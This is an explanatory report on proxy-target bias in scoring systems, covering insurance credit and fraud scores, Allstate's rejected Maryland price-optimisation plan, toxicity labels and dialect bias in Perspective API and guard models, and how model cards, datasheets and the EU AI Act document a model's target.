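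A correlation with claims also doesn't determine how large the surcharge should be. Baddour (2026), of the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, made this point to a Texas Senate committee in June. In 67% of the car insurance filings her group had obtained, customers with poor credit paid more than double what otherwise identical customers with excellent credit paid. That gap is wider than the FTC's figure of 1.7, but the two figures are based on different periods, types of coverage and definitions of poor credit, so they don't prove overcharging. A proper comparison would require each insurer's model and claims. Texas law makes the credit models public, but only 35% of the car insurers in the records had supplied theirs.

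### A claim is not the same as a loss

An insurer's records show claims, and people don't claim for everything that goes wrong. Blonz and colleagues divide the expected cost of a policy into three parts:

$$E[\text{claim}] = P(\text{event}) \times E[\text{damage} \mid \text{event}] \times P(\text{file} \mid \text{damage}).$$

Suppose two homeowners each have a 10% chance this year of a leak that does $3,000 of damage, so each has an expected damage of $300. One has savings and would claim only half the time, to keep a clean record. The other could not pay a plumber without the insurance money and would claim 90% of the time. Ignoring deductibles, their expected claims are $150 and $270. An insurer that set prices in proportion to perfectly accurate predictions of claims would charge the second homeowner 80% more for the same risk of a leak.

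Whether this is proxy-target bias depends on what the premium is meant to reflect. The insurer pays the claims, so the second homeowner is more expensive to insure. If the premium is meant to reflect the danger to the house, the label overstates the risk for people without savings, who also tend to have worse credit.

Blonz and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. Homeowners with low credit scores paid more per dollar of predicted disaster damage, as they would if insurers expected them to claim more often. They also considered whether the price gap arose because people with weak credit put off repairs, but the gap remained for new homes, which need fewer repairs.

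Filing habits probably explain less in car insurance. The FTC suggested that drivers short of money might claim for minor damage that others would pay for themselves. If that were the main reason for their extra claims, their average claim should be smaller, but for most types of cover it was not. The customer's credit score also predicted claims for damage to other people's property, which are usually started by the other driver, whose savings have nothing to do with that score.

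The label can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Claims data record what the insurer paid, so if the insurer wrongly refuses one group's claims, that group will look cheaper to insure than it should.

### A loss ratio contains the old price

Dividing claims by premiums is a convenient way to control for everything an insurer already prices. Say a young driver has expected claims of $1,200 and pays a $2,000 premium, while an older driver has expected claims of $600 and pays $1,000. Both have a loss ratio of 0.60, so using this ratio as the label removes the effect of age, and the model can detect risks that the premium missed.

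The calculation works only if the old premiums were right. Suppose two groups of drivers each cost $600 a year in claims, but one pays $1,000 and the other pays $800 because it haggled. Their loss ratios are 0.60 and 0.75. A model trained on loss ratio will rate the hagglers as 25% worse, even though their claims cost the same.

The FTC notes that loss ratios can also hide the effect of credit when the old premiums already depended on it. If drivers with low scores cost $900 in claims and pay $1,500 in premiums, and drivers with high scores cost $600 and pay $1,000, the loss ratio is 0.60 for both. A new model based on that ratio would show no link between credit and risk, because the old surcharge had already accounted for it. Developers can avoid this by dividing claims by an index of risk that leaves credit out.

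A score trained on one insurer's loss ratios may also mislead another insurer with different prices. That matters because, among car insurers that used scores in 2007, those using a score developed by another company had about half the market share.

### Allstate's plan for Maryland

*Price optimisation* means setting a customer's price partly by something other than expected cost, usually how likely the customer is to leave if the price rises. The best-documented example is a plan that Allstate submitted to Maryland's insurance regulator in 2013. After the regulator asked questions, Allstate supplied figures for each of its roughly 93,000 car insurance policies in the state. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed these figures with Consumer Reports.

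Allstate had a new risk model, which it considered more accurate than its old one. For each policy, the filing gave the current premium, the premium the new model indicated, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. Allstate adjusted the indicated premium to get the proposed one, using a "retention model" that estimated how likely customers were to stay after a price change. Its stated aim was to avoid losing customers to sudden large increases.

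The Markup found that Allstate's proposed increases depended mainly on what customers were already paying. Most increases stopped at about 5%, but customers who paid more than about $1,884 every six months and were due an increase of at least $381 could face up to 20%. Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County needed almost the same percentage increase for their premiums to match their risk, but Allstate proposed a much larger one for the man with the higher premium.

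| | Increase the risk model indicated | Increase Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Paying $814.48 | 21.8% | 4.8% ($39.17) |
| Paying $2,617.42 | 21.7% | 20.0% ($522.45) |

Allstate's proposal would have barely lowered premiums for customers who were overpaying according to the risk model. More than half of the policies were due a reduction, but no reduction exceeded half a percent. The median customer in this group was overpaying by $150.04 and would have saved $1.92. One man was paying $6,149.75 against an indicated premium of $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed to reduce his premium by $5.83.

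Among customers aged 63 or over, 70.8% were due a reduction. The largest increases went disproportionately to men, people aged 41 to 62, and people in areas where more than 75% of residents were not White.

Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014 as unfairly discriminatory because it treated customers with the same risk differently. Allstate told The Markup that its rating plans comply with state laws and that the Maryland proposal was meant to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". It called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan never took effect. Allstate maintains that it withdrew the filing, but the regulator's spokesman said it did so only after the denial letter. The company had earlier defended the method as a consistent, mathematical replacement for judgement.

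Phasing in large changes can be reasonable. An insurer that limits increases gives up revenue, so it must also limit reductions to keep total revenue the same. But this does not explain why people with higher premiums should face a limit four times as high. The journalists inferred the pattern from the prices and did not see the retention model, though a simple decision tree using the current premium, the change due and a few customer details correctly sorted 99.7% of held-back policies into reductions, small increases and large increases.

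The stated target was the risk of a claim, and Allstate may well have predicted it accurately. But the operating objective also included keeping customers, and in 2013 Allstate's chief executive, Thomas Wilson, told investors that price optimisation had helped the company do that. An auditor who compared the risk model's predictions with later claims might have found no fault, because prices departed from risk only after the model had estimated it. In most such filings, regulators don't see customer-level prices. The Markup reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings and found only this one detailed enough for its analysis.

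By 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, DC, had issued statements prohibiting price optimisation. Allstate's plans in at least 10 states still mentioned a retention model, though nobody outside the company could tell whether it worked like the Maryland one. *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (The Markup, 2022) reports that experts accused the company of overcharging its most loyal California customers by about $1 billion over a decade. Allstate has since agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 1.2 million California policyholders, according to Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that announced the settlement.

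### Scores that look for fraud

Insurers also score claims after customers file them, to decide which to pay quickly and which to investigate. These scores are meant to predict fraud, but the recorded label is usually fraud that somebody found or a claim that an investigator thought suspicious. Investigators can find fraud only in the claims they examine.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each file 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent. Investigators check a random 30% of claims from the first neighbourhood and a random 10% from the second, and catch every fraud they check. They will record about 15 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on these records will score claims from the first neighbourhood as three times as likely to be fraudulent, and the insurer will send more investigators there.

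*Huskey v. State Farm*, a case in the federal court in Chicago, may make some of this public. Jacqueline Huskey sued in December 2022, and a second Black homeowner, Riian Wynn, later joined her. They allege that State Farm's automated claims tools subject Black policyholders to more scrutiny and delay. Their complaint relies on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. State Farm disputes the allegations.

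In September 2023, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed two of the claims but allowed a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. She decided only that the allegations were plausible. The survey compares how customers fared, but it cannot show which tool caused the difference or what label its developers used. The plaintiffs would need State Farm's internal records for that, which the ruling lets them request.

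### Proxy discrimination and a price that avoids it

Most insurance regulation on this subject concerns inputs. Lawyers and actuaries use the term *proxy discrimination* when an insurer uses a neutral factor in place of a protected characteristic, but they disagree on whether the substitution has to be deliberate. The National Council of Insurance Legislators adopted a definition in 2021 that requires intent. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) also includes unintentional cases in which the factor is useful to the insurer at least partly because it correlates with the protected group.

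Actuaries usually mean something more mathematical: a model that never sees a protected characteristic can still infer it from the permitted inputs and price accordingly. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, proposed a formula to prevent this. Let $\mu(x,g)$ be the expected claims cost of a customer with permitted inputs $x$ in group $g$. A model that simply leaves out group membership will charge

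$$\mu(x) = \sum_g \mu(x,g)\,P(G=g \mid X=x).$$

The last term is the problem, because it guesses the customer's group from $x$. Lindholm and colleagues replace it with the group's share of all customers, which is the same for everyone:

$$h^*(x) = \sum_g \mu(x,g)\,P(G=g).$$

A hypothetical insurer has equal numbers of city and country customers, and equal numbers of customers in groups A and B. Four-fifths of city customers belong to group B, and four-fifths of country customers belong to group A. The expected claims costs and resulting prices are as follows.

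| | Cost, group A | Cost, group B | Price if the model leaves out group | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | $500 | $700 | $660 | $600 |
| Country | $400 | $600 | $440 | $500 |

Within each group, living in the city adds $100 to the cost. When the model leaves out group membership, the city price is $220 higher because it also reflects the mix of groups living there. The formula brings the difference back to $100. The average premium stays at $550 in this example, but in general the total can change, and the insurer then has to adjust its prices to cover its costs. The insurer also needs to know the group membership of at least some customers to estimate $\mu(x,g)$.

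The FTC's proxy test is similar in that it estimates the effect of the score with race in the model. Neither method corrects a biased label. Suppose city and country customers suffer the same damage, and the extra $100 arises only because city customers claim for dents that country customers hammer out themselves. Under the discrimination-free price, city customers still pay the extra $100, because the formula takes $Y$, the recorded claims, as given. Since most of group B lives in the city, its members pay $60 more on average ($580 against $520) for the same damage.

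### Colorado's tests

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. The state has adopted rules on how insurers must govern these models, first for life insurance and then, from October 2025, for car and health insurance as well. The numerical tests come from a draft rule for life insurance that its insurance division published in September 2023. In outline, the insurer would do the following:

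1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address, using a variant of BISG.
2. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for White applicants, controlling for age, sex, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of cover.
3. Make the same comparison for the premium per $1,000 of cover among people who got a policy.
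4. Stop if a difference is not statistically significant, or if it is smaller than 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.
5. If a difference is larger, test the outside data to find which variables contribute to it.

No step in the draft examines what the developers trained the model to predict. Unlike an accuracy test, though, the draft compares decisions and prices directly, so a biased label that raises one group's premiums by 5% or more should trigger further testing even if the model predicts the label perfectly. But that further testing looks for the cause only among the inputs.

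The law's definition of unfair discrimination also makes a biased label hard to challenge. An outcome that is disproportionately bad for a protected group is unfair only if it exceeds a reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. So an insurer whose claims records overstate one group's risk could use those records to defend its prices.

### The August 2026 letter

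On 3 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Ayanna Pressley and 18 other Democrats in Congress wrote to USAA, State Farm, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Farmers and Allstate about credit scores in home insurance (Davidson (2026), in *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores*). The Senate Banking Committee (2026) has published the letter to Allstate, which contains twelve questions and a deadline of 17 August. The lawmakers asked which parts of a credit file the company uses and how much weight they carry, whether credit scores affect fraud investigations, and whether customers with low scores get paid less often when they claim.

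Developers train insurance scores on claims, so the lawmakers' argument about repayment is true but irrelevant. They wrote in their letter that insurers have no need to predict repayment, since they can cancel a policy if the customer stops paying. They did not directly ask which outcome the score predicts, though they did request copies of the rating model as it relates to credit.

According to NAIC's summary, insurers generally respond to such criticism by saying that scores make prices more accurate and that lower-risk customers would pay more without them. The industry also objected to a separate request by Warren and Senator Josh Hawley for claims data, saying that the senators misunderstand what can affect claims (Hemenway (2026), in *Industry Reacts to Senators' Letter for Claims Data and Recent Reports*).

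One question in the August letter is whether, in states that prohibit credit scores, customers who would have scored badly still file more claims and cost more. An insurer could produce useful evidence on this from its own records, and premiums in those states should not already include a credit surcharge. But if these customers do cost more, that would not show whether they suffer more damage or only claim for more of it. To tell, someone would have to inspect a sample of roofs after a hailstorm, including those whose owners never filed a claim.

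## What do content moderation scores measure?

The label behind a content moderation score is usually a person's opinion rather than an event such as an insurance claim. A company pays people to read comments and mark the toxic ones, and a model learns to predict how such people would mark new comments. Platforms use the score to help decide what to publish, hide or send to a moderator.

The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free scoring service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

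### From a definition to a decision

A platform usually wants to reduce harm or get users to follow its rules, but Perspective's developers started from a definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, while the labelling instructions required only one of the two. A rater could therefore mark "This council is run by idiots" as toxic because it is rude, even though it probably wouldn't drive anyone out of a discussion about the council.

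According to ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party guide that reproduces much of Perspective's documentation, 3 to 10 paid raters then judge whether each training comment is toxic, and the label is the share who say it is. If 6 out of 10 do, the label is 0.6. The model is trained to predict this share from the text alone. Developers can send the API information about the surrounding conversation, but this doesn't affect the score.

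Each site then picks a threshold. The guide suggests that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher with a large team might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. These thresholds depend partly on how much staff have time to read, which is unrelated to how harmful a comment is. The guide also warns against fully automated moderation.

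### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

According to the same guide, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores have no such real-world meaning, because Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score $s$ is exactly right on such data. On a forum where a share $\pi$ of comments is toxic, the chance that a comment with that score is toxic is

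$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

If 10% of the forum's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 has a 50% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.7 has a 21% chance.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so the scores changed over time. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts for testing language models, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Scores vary by language too. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) estimated that a site using Perspective would moderate about four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets.

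### "I am a gay man"

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity model gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the developers had tested the model on separate data and audited the raters' labels, but users still found the problem.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the bias to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. In a sample kept out of training, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, roughly 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic.

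To measure the problem, the Jigsaw team put identity terms into friendly and hateful template sentences, producing 77,000 test sentences with known labels. They then added to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms. The differences in false positive rates between terms shrank by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink the differences.

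The problem came from unrepresentative data rather than a biased label. The raters may have marked every comment correctly, and adding more representative examples helped. Dixon and colleagues note that the effect on users depends on what a site does with the score. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If every comment must be reviewed before it appears and moderators start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may be published sooner than others.

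### Ratings of African American English

Adding examples doesn't help if the raters misjudge a group's speech. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs of this in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one, of about 100,000.

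Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that raters had not marked offensive, compared with 9.0% for White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). Both results are possible only if raters had marked at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test data offensive. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so it is not a typical sample of tweets in either dialect. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for African American English.

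Even the 46.3% may understate the problem, because it is calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If raters wrongly marked a harmless tweet offensive, flagging it counts as a correct prediction.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the raters. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. They asked a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English (workers could also answer "maybe" or "no").

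| What workers considered | Could offend anyone | Offends the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about dialect significantly reduced workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but not of whether it offended them. Information about race significantly reduced both. The text was the same each time, so the ratings must partly reflect what workers assume about the speaker. The experiment can't establish which ratings are right. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

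Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the dialect gap in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to predict abuse more often in African American English.

### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose 80% of a platform's raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. One comment is a greeting in group B's slang, which 70% of A's raters and 10% of B's consider toxic. Another is a coded insult aimed at group B, which 20% of A's raters and 90% of B's consider toxic. Overall, 58% of raters consider the greeting toxic and 34% consider the insult toxic, so a majority vote labels the greeting toxic and the insult non-toxic.

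A classifier that reproduces both labels scores 100% on a standard test, but it agrees with 75% of the individual judgements from group A and only 10% of those from group B. Group B's members have their own greeting removed and still see the insult.

Perspective's labels record the share of raters who objected to a comment, so they show how much raters disagreed but not who disagreed. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would still hide the greeting and publish the insult.

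Raters differ in systematic ways. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a research review, reports that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language but more in African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language better matched the ratings of people who scored high on that scale.

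In Sap and colleagues' data, two workers asked whether a tweet could offend anyone gave the same answer 76% of the time. A classifier that always gave the most common answer for each tweet would be 100% accurate against majority labels. Against individual workers' answers, its accuracy would be between 76% and 87%, depending on whether the disagreement was concentrated in a few tweets or spread across all of them. No classifier that gives everyone the same answer could match individual workers' answers more often.

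### Do newer systems still have these gaps?

Perspective's influence will outlast the service. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Developers of large language models have also used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from training data, and researchers have used it to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues warn that using it for both can hide errors. If the filter removes harmless text in African American English, a test that uses the same scores won't reveal the loss.

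*How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model from the makers of Detoxify, and found that it flagged one dialect more often than another at any threshold, even when the meaning was the same. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a related problem in emotion detection. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of cases for African American English and 25% for general American English. Black annotators fluent in African American English supplied the reference labels for tweets in that dialect.

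Commercial services also make both kinds of error. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them with more than five million queries in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements that mostly avoid slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. By contrast, Google's separate text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

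Many platforms are turning to language models, including *guard models*, which developers train to check text against a written policy. The policy makes the stated target easier to see, but models can still apply it differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often rated the same sentence very differently, especially when it was about certain groups. Some sentences used a slur to say something kind. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

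In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it as a term of pride or friendship. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation systems and general-purpose models performed similarly. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, where possible, changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

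The design of the test may explain part of the disagreement. The community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post alone may not reveal. Chance and Chang also counted any flag from Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, so a flag for sexual content would count as an error if the slur was friendly. The models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

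Telling a model about dialect may not help the way it helped human raters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge people's traits from their tweets, and naming the dialect often made the judgements more biased. This result is a reason to test such instructions before relying on them, although the task was not moderation.

Guard models can also miss harm expressed without open hostility. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guard models detected hateful and toxic text well but were much worse at detecting stereotypes. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 90% on one test and zero on others. Stereotypes may fall outside the policy a model was trained to enforce, so a low score on them may reflect the choice of target more than a failure to predict it.

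### Offence, harm or rule-breaking?

Measuring proxy-target bias in a moderation score requires first choosing the outcome the score is meant to predict. There are at least three possibilities: whether a comment offends someone, whether it causes harm, and whether it breaks the site's rules. A friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur may offend a stranger, harm nobody, and break the rules on one site but not on another. Whether flagging that greeting is an error depends on which outcome the score is meant to predict.

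The case for predicting offence is that a discussion should be bearable for the people in it, and that their reactions are fairly cheap to collect. Perspective's website offers only a score for "perceived impact". On this view, if most readers of a site react as the raters did, a high score for African American English accurately predicts their reaction, but it may also reproduce their prejudice. The results also depend on how raters are asked about offence. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of African American English tweets could offend someone, but that only 26.9% offended them personally. That difference is larger than the effect of telling workers about dialect or race.

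Harm is a better reason for removing someone's speech. Online abuse can damage people's mental health, silence them or lead to violence, and a politely worded claim that one race is worth less than others may do more damage than a swear word. But raters can only guess at a comment's effects. Measuring harm would require following the people who read or received the comment, and the harm might take months to appear or come from many comments together.

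Rule-breaking is easier to check because a platform can compare a comment with a written policy. But policies differ. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a friendly greeting containing a racial slur does not do. The policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, explicitly mentions racial slurs. The two models could therefore disagree about the greeting even if each applied its own policy correctly. A policy can also be unfair, and a model that enforces it perfectly will repeat that unfairness.

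Using moderators' past removals as labels adds the problem of selective labels. Moderators review only comments that a user reported or a filter flagged. If users report one group's comments more often, that group will have more recorded violations even if its members break the rules no more often than anyone else.

Researchers have sometimes used Perspective to measure things it was not designed for. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review describes a study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. Politicians can be uncivil in polite language, so this result is weak evidence of how well Perspective predicts rudeness.

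### Engagement as a target

Social media platforms also score posts to decide which ones to show first. A common label is engagement, which includes clicks, replies, shares and time spent. The intended outcome might be that people see posts they value.

In a 2025 experiment cited in Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from people's feeds. Those people then spent less time on social media, viewed less content and saw fewer adverts. This challenges Perspective's definition, since toxic posts seem to keep at least some people in the discussion. It also suggests that a model trained to predict engagement will tend to rank some toxic posts highly. This would do more harm to groups that are often targets of abuse, because hostility towards an out-group strongly predicts how often people share a post.

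Less time on the site does not prove that people preferred the toxic feed. To find out which posts people valued, the platform would have to ask them, because it records twenty minutes spent arguing with a post someone wishes she had never seen the same way it records twenty minutes spent looking at a friend's wedding photos.

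## What do model cards and other required documents say about the target?

People outside a company rarely have the records to compare its scores with a better measure of the intended outcome, so they usually have to rely on the developers' documentation. The best-known form is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every model they release, because users were discovering systematic errors only after deploying models. Their template has nine sections.

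| Section | What the developer fills in | Bearing on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, inputs | The developer's identity may hint at the operating objective |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, uses to avoid | Gives the stated target |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | None |
| Metrics | Performance measures and cut-offs, with reasons | The cut-off may reveal the operating objective |
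| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, processing | May reveal the recorded label |
| Training data | The same if possible, or at least how the data divide between groups | May reveal the recorded label, but the developer can withhold it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | None, because the results treat the label as correct |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, precautions | A place to admit a known mismatch |
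| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests | A place to admit a known mismatch |

The template requires developers to give reasons for their choice of performance measures, cut-offs, test data and groups. But no field requires them to name the intended outcome, define the label, or justify using the label in place of that outcome.

A developer could therefore write an accurate model card for the hospital score in the 2019 study, completing all nine sections more thoroughly than most cards do, without mentioning spending. The intended use would be finding patients with complex health needs. The evaluation data would be insurance claims from about 50,000 patients, 12% of them Black. The metric would be calibration by race, and the results would show that Black and White patients with the same score had similar outcomes the following year.

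The two example cards in the paper go further than the template requires. The first, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, explains that annotators judged smiles by physical appearance rather than underlying emotion. It also warns against the most likely misreading of that label, which is that the model can detect how people feel.

The second card covers Perspective's toxicity model. It states that the model predicts whether people will *perceive* a comment as toxic, defines toxicity, and says that crowdworkers provided the labels, but it doesn't say who those crowdworkers were. Its results by group cover identity terms such as "gay" and "lesbian" but not dialect, so they don't show how raters treat African American English.

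Mitchell and colleagues put details about annotators, such as their instructions and pay, in separate dataset documentation. They acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised well enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

### The label in a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a document for the data itself. A datasheet is a long list of questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and who paid for it. One question is whether each entry has a "label or target" and, if so, what it is. For a dataset built to train the hospital score, the accurate answer would be "total medical spending in the coming year". That answer would reveal the problem, but the model card has no field for it.

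The questions about accuracy are less helpful, because payment records can all be correct and still be a poor guide to illness. Dataset creators have to explain whether they checked any values that people reported about themselves or that were inferred from other data. Insurers record spending directly, so a creator could reasonably skip the question.

A bigger difficulty is that whoever writes the datasheet may not know which label a developer will choose years later. An insurer's claims database, for example, contains spending, diagnoses and prescriptions, and a developer could use any of them. The developer's model card has no field for recording the choice, so both documents can be complete and still omit the most important decision. Gebru and colleagues are clear that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough information to expose a lack of it.

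### What developers write in practice

Most evidence on real model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards there. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often skipped limitations and evaluation. The training section might well name the label a model predicts, but a developer who knew of a problem with that label would be more likely to mention it under limitations.

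*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) examined 500 popular models for sentiment analysis, which sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four people compared each card with the 39 items in Hugging Face's template and marked every item as fully, partly or not documented. About 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation. About 96% of the cards contained nothing about bias, risks or limitations, and only about 15% of the developers disclosed their training data.

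If a model card lists the three sentiment categories but omits the training dataset, a reader may not know what "positive" means. Most of the models with disclosed data were trained on one or more of three datasets. In one, the labels for Amazon reviews come from customers' star ratings. In another, annotators judged the sentiment of tweets. In the third, people with a business background judged whether a piece of financial news was good or bad for investors. "The company will cut 500 jobs" could be labeled negative as a tweet and positive as financial news.

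Kadasi and colleagues also found that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance on the cards. Well-documented models tended to get more downloads, but the correlation between downloads and performance was weak, at most 0.27.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) looked beyond the model card template and drew 43 requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training or results, but developers concentrated on their models' capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook fairness. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that the original template introduced ethical considerations as a vague idea near the end.

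These ten cards seem much better than the 500 that Kadasi and colleagues examined, but the sample was small and favourable. Five came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face. A good account of data quality may also reveal little about the target. The guidelines call for data that are current, complete, representative and tested, and a hospital's spending records could meet that standard.

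In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) present a tool that uses a language model to draft a model card from the model's files and any paper about it. They tested it on 48 models that already had long, detailed cards. Twenty-six of the drafts (54%) were entirely correct, and most errors in the others were minor. The drafts matched the human versions well on facts and less well on sections that need interpretation, such as caveats. The paper was the tool's most important input, and many models don't have one.

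A second tool from the same researchers rearranges existing cards into a standard order and writes "Not available" wherever the developer provided nothing, which makes omissions much easier to spot. But the standard order is Mitchell and colleagues' template plus sections on how to use the model and what hardware it needs. No section covers why the developer chose the label, so the rearranged card will not show when that explanation is missing.

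A stronger language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could not recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets partly because they wanted the questions to make people think, and perhaps change their plans, while building the dataset. A developer who has to explain in writing why spending represents illness, rather than approve a generated explanation, might choose another label.

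### What European law requires

Few commercial credit or insurance scores appear on Hugging Face. Their most detailed documentation is usually a file that a law or regulator requires, and far fewer people have access to it than to a public model card.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest written requirements on the target. They apply to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Systems for pricing car insurance or moderating content are not included. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, the labelling procedures, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Article 10 also requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

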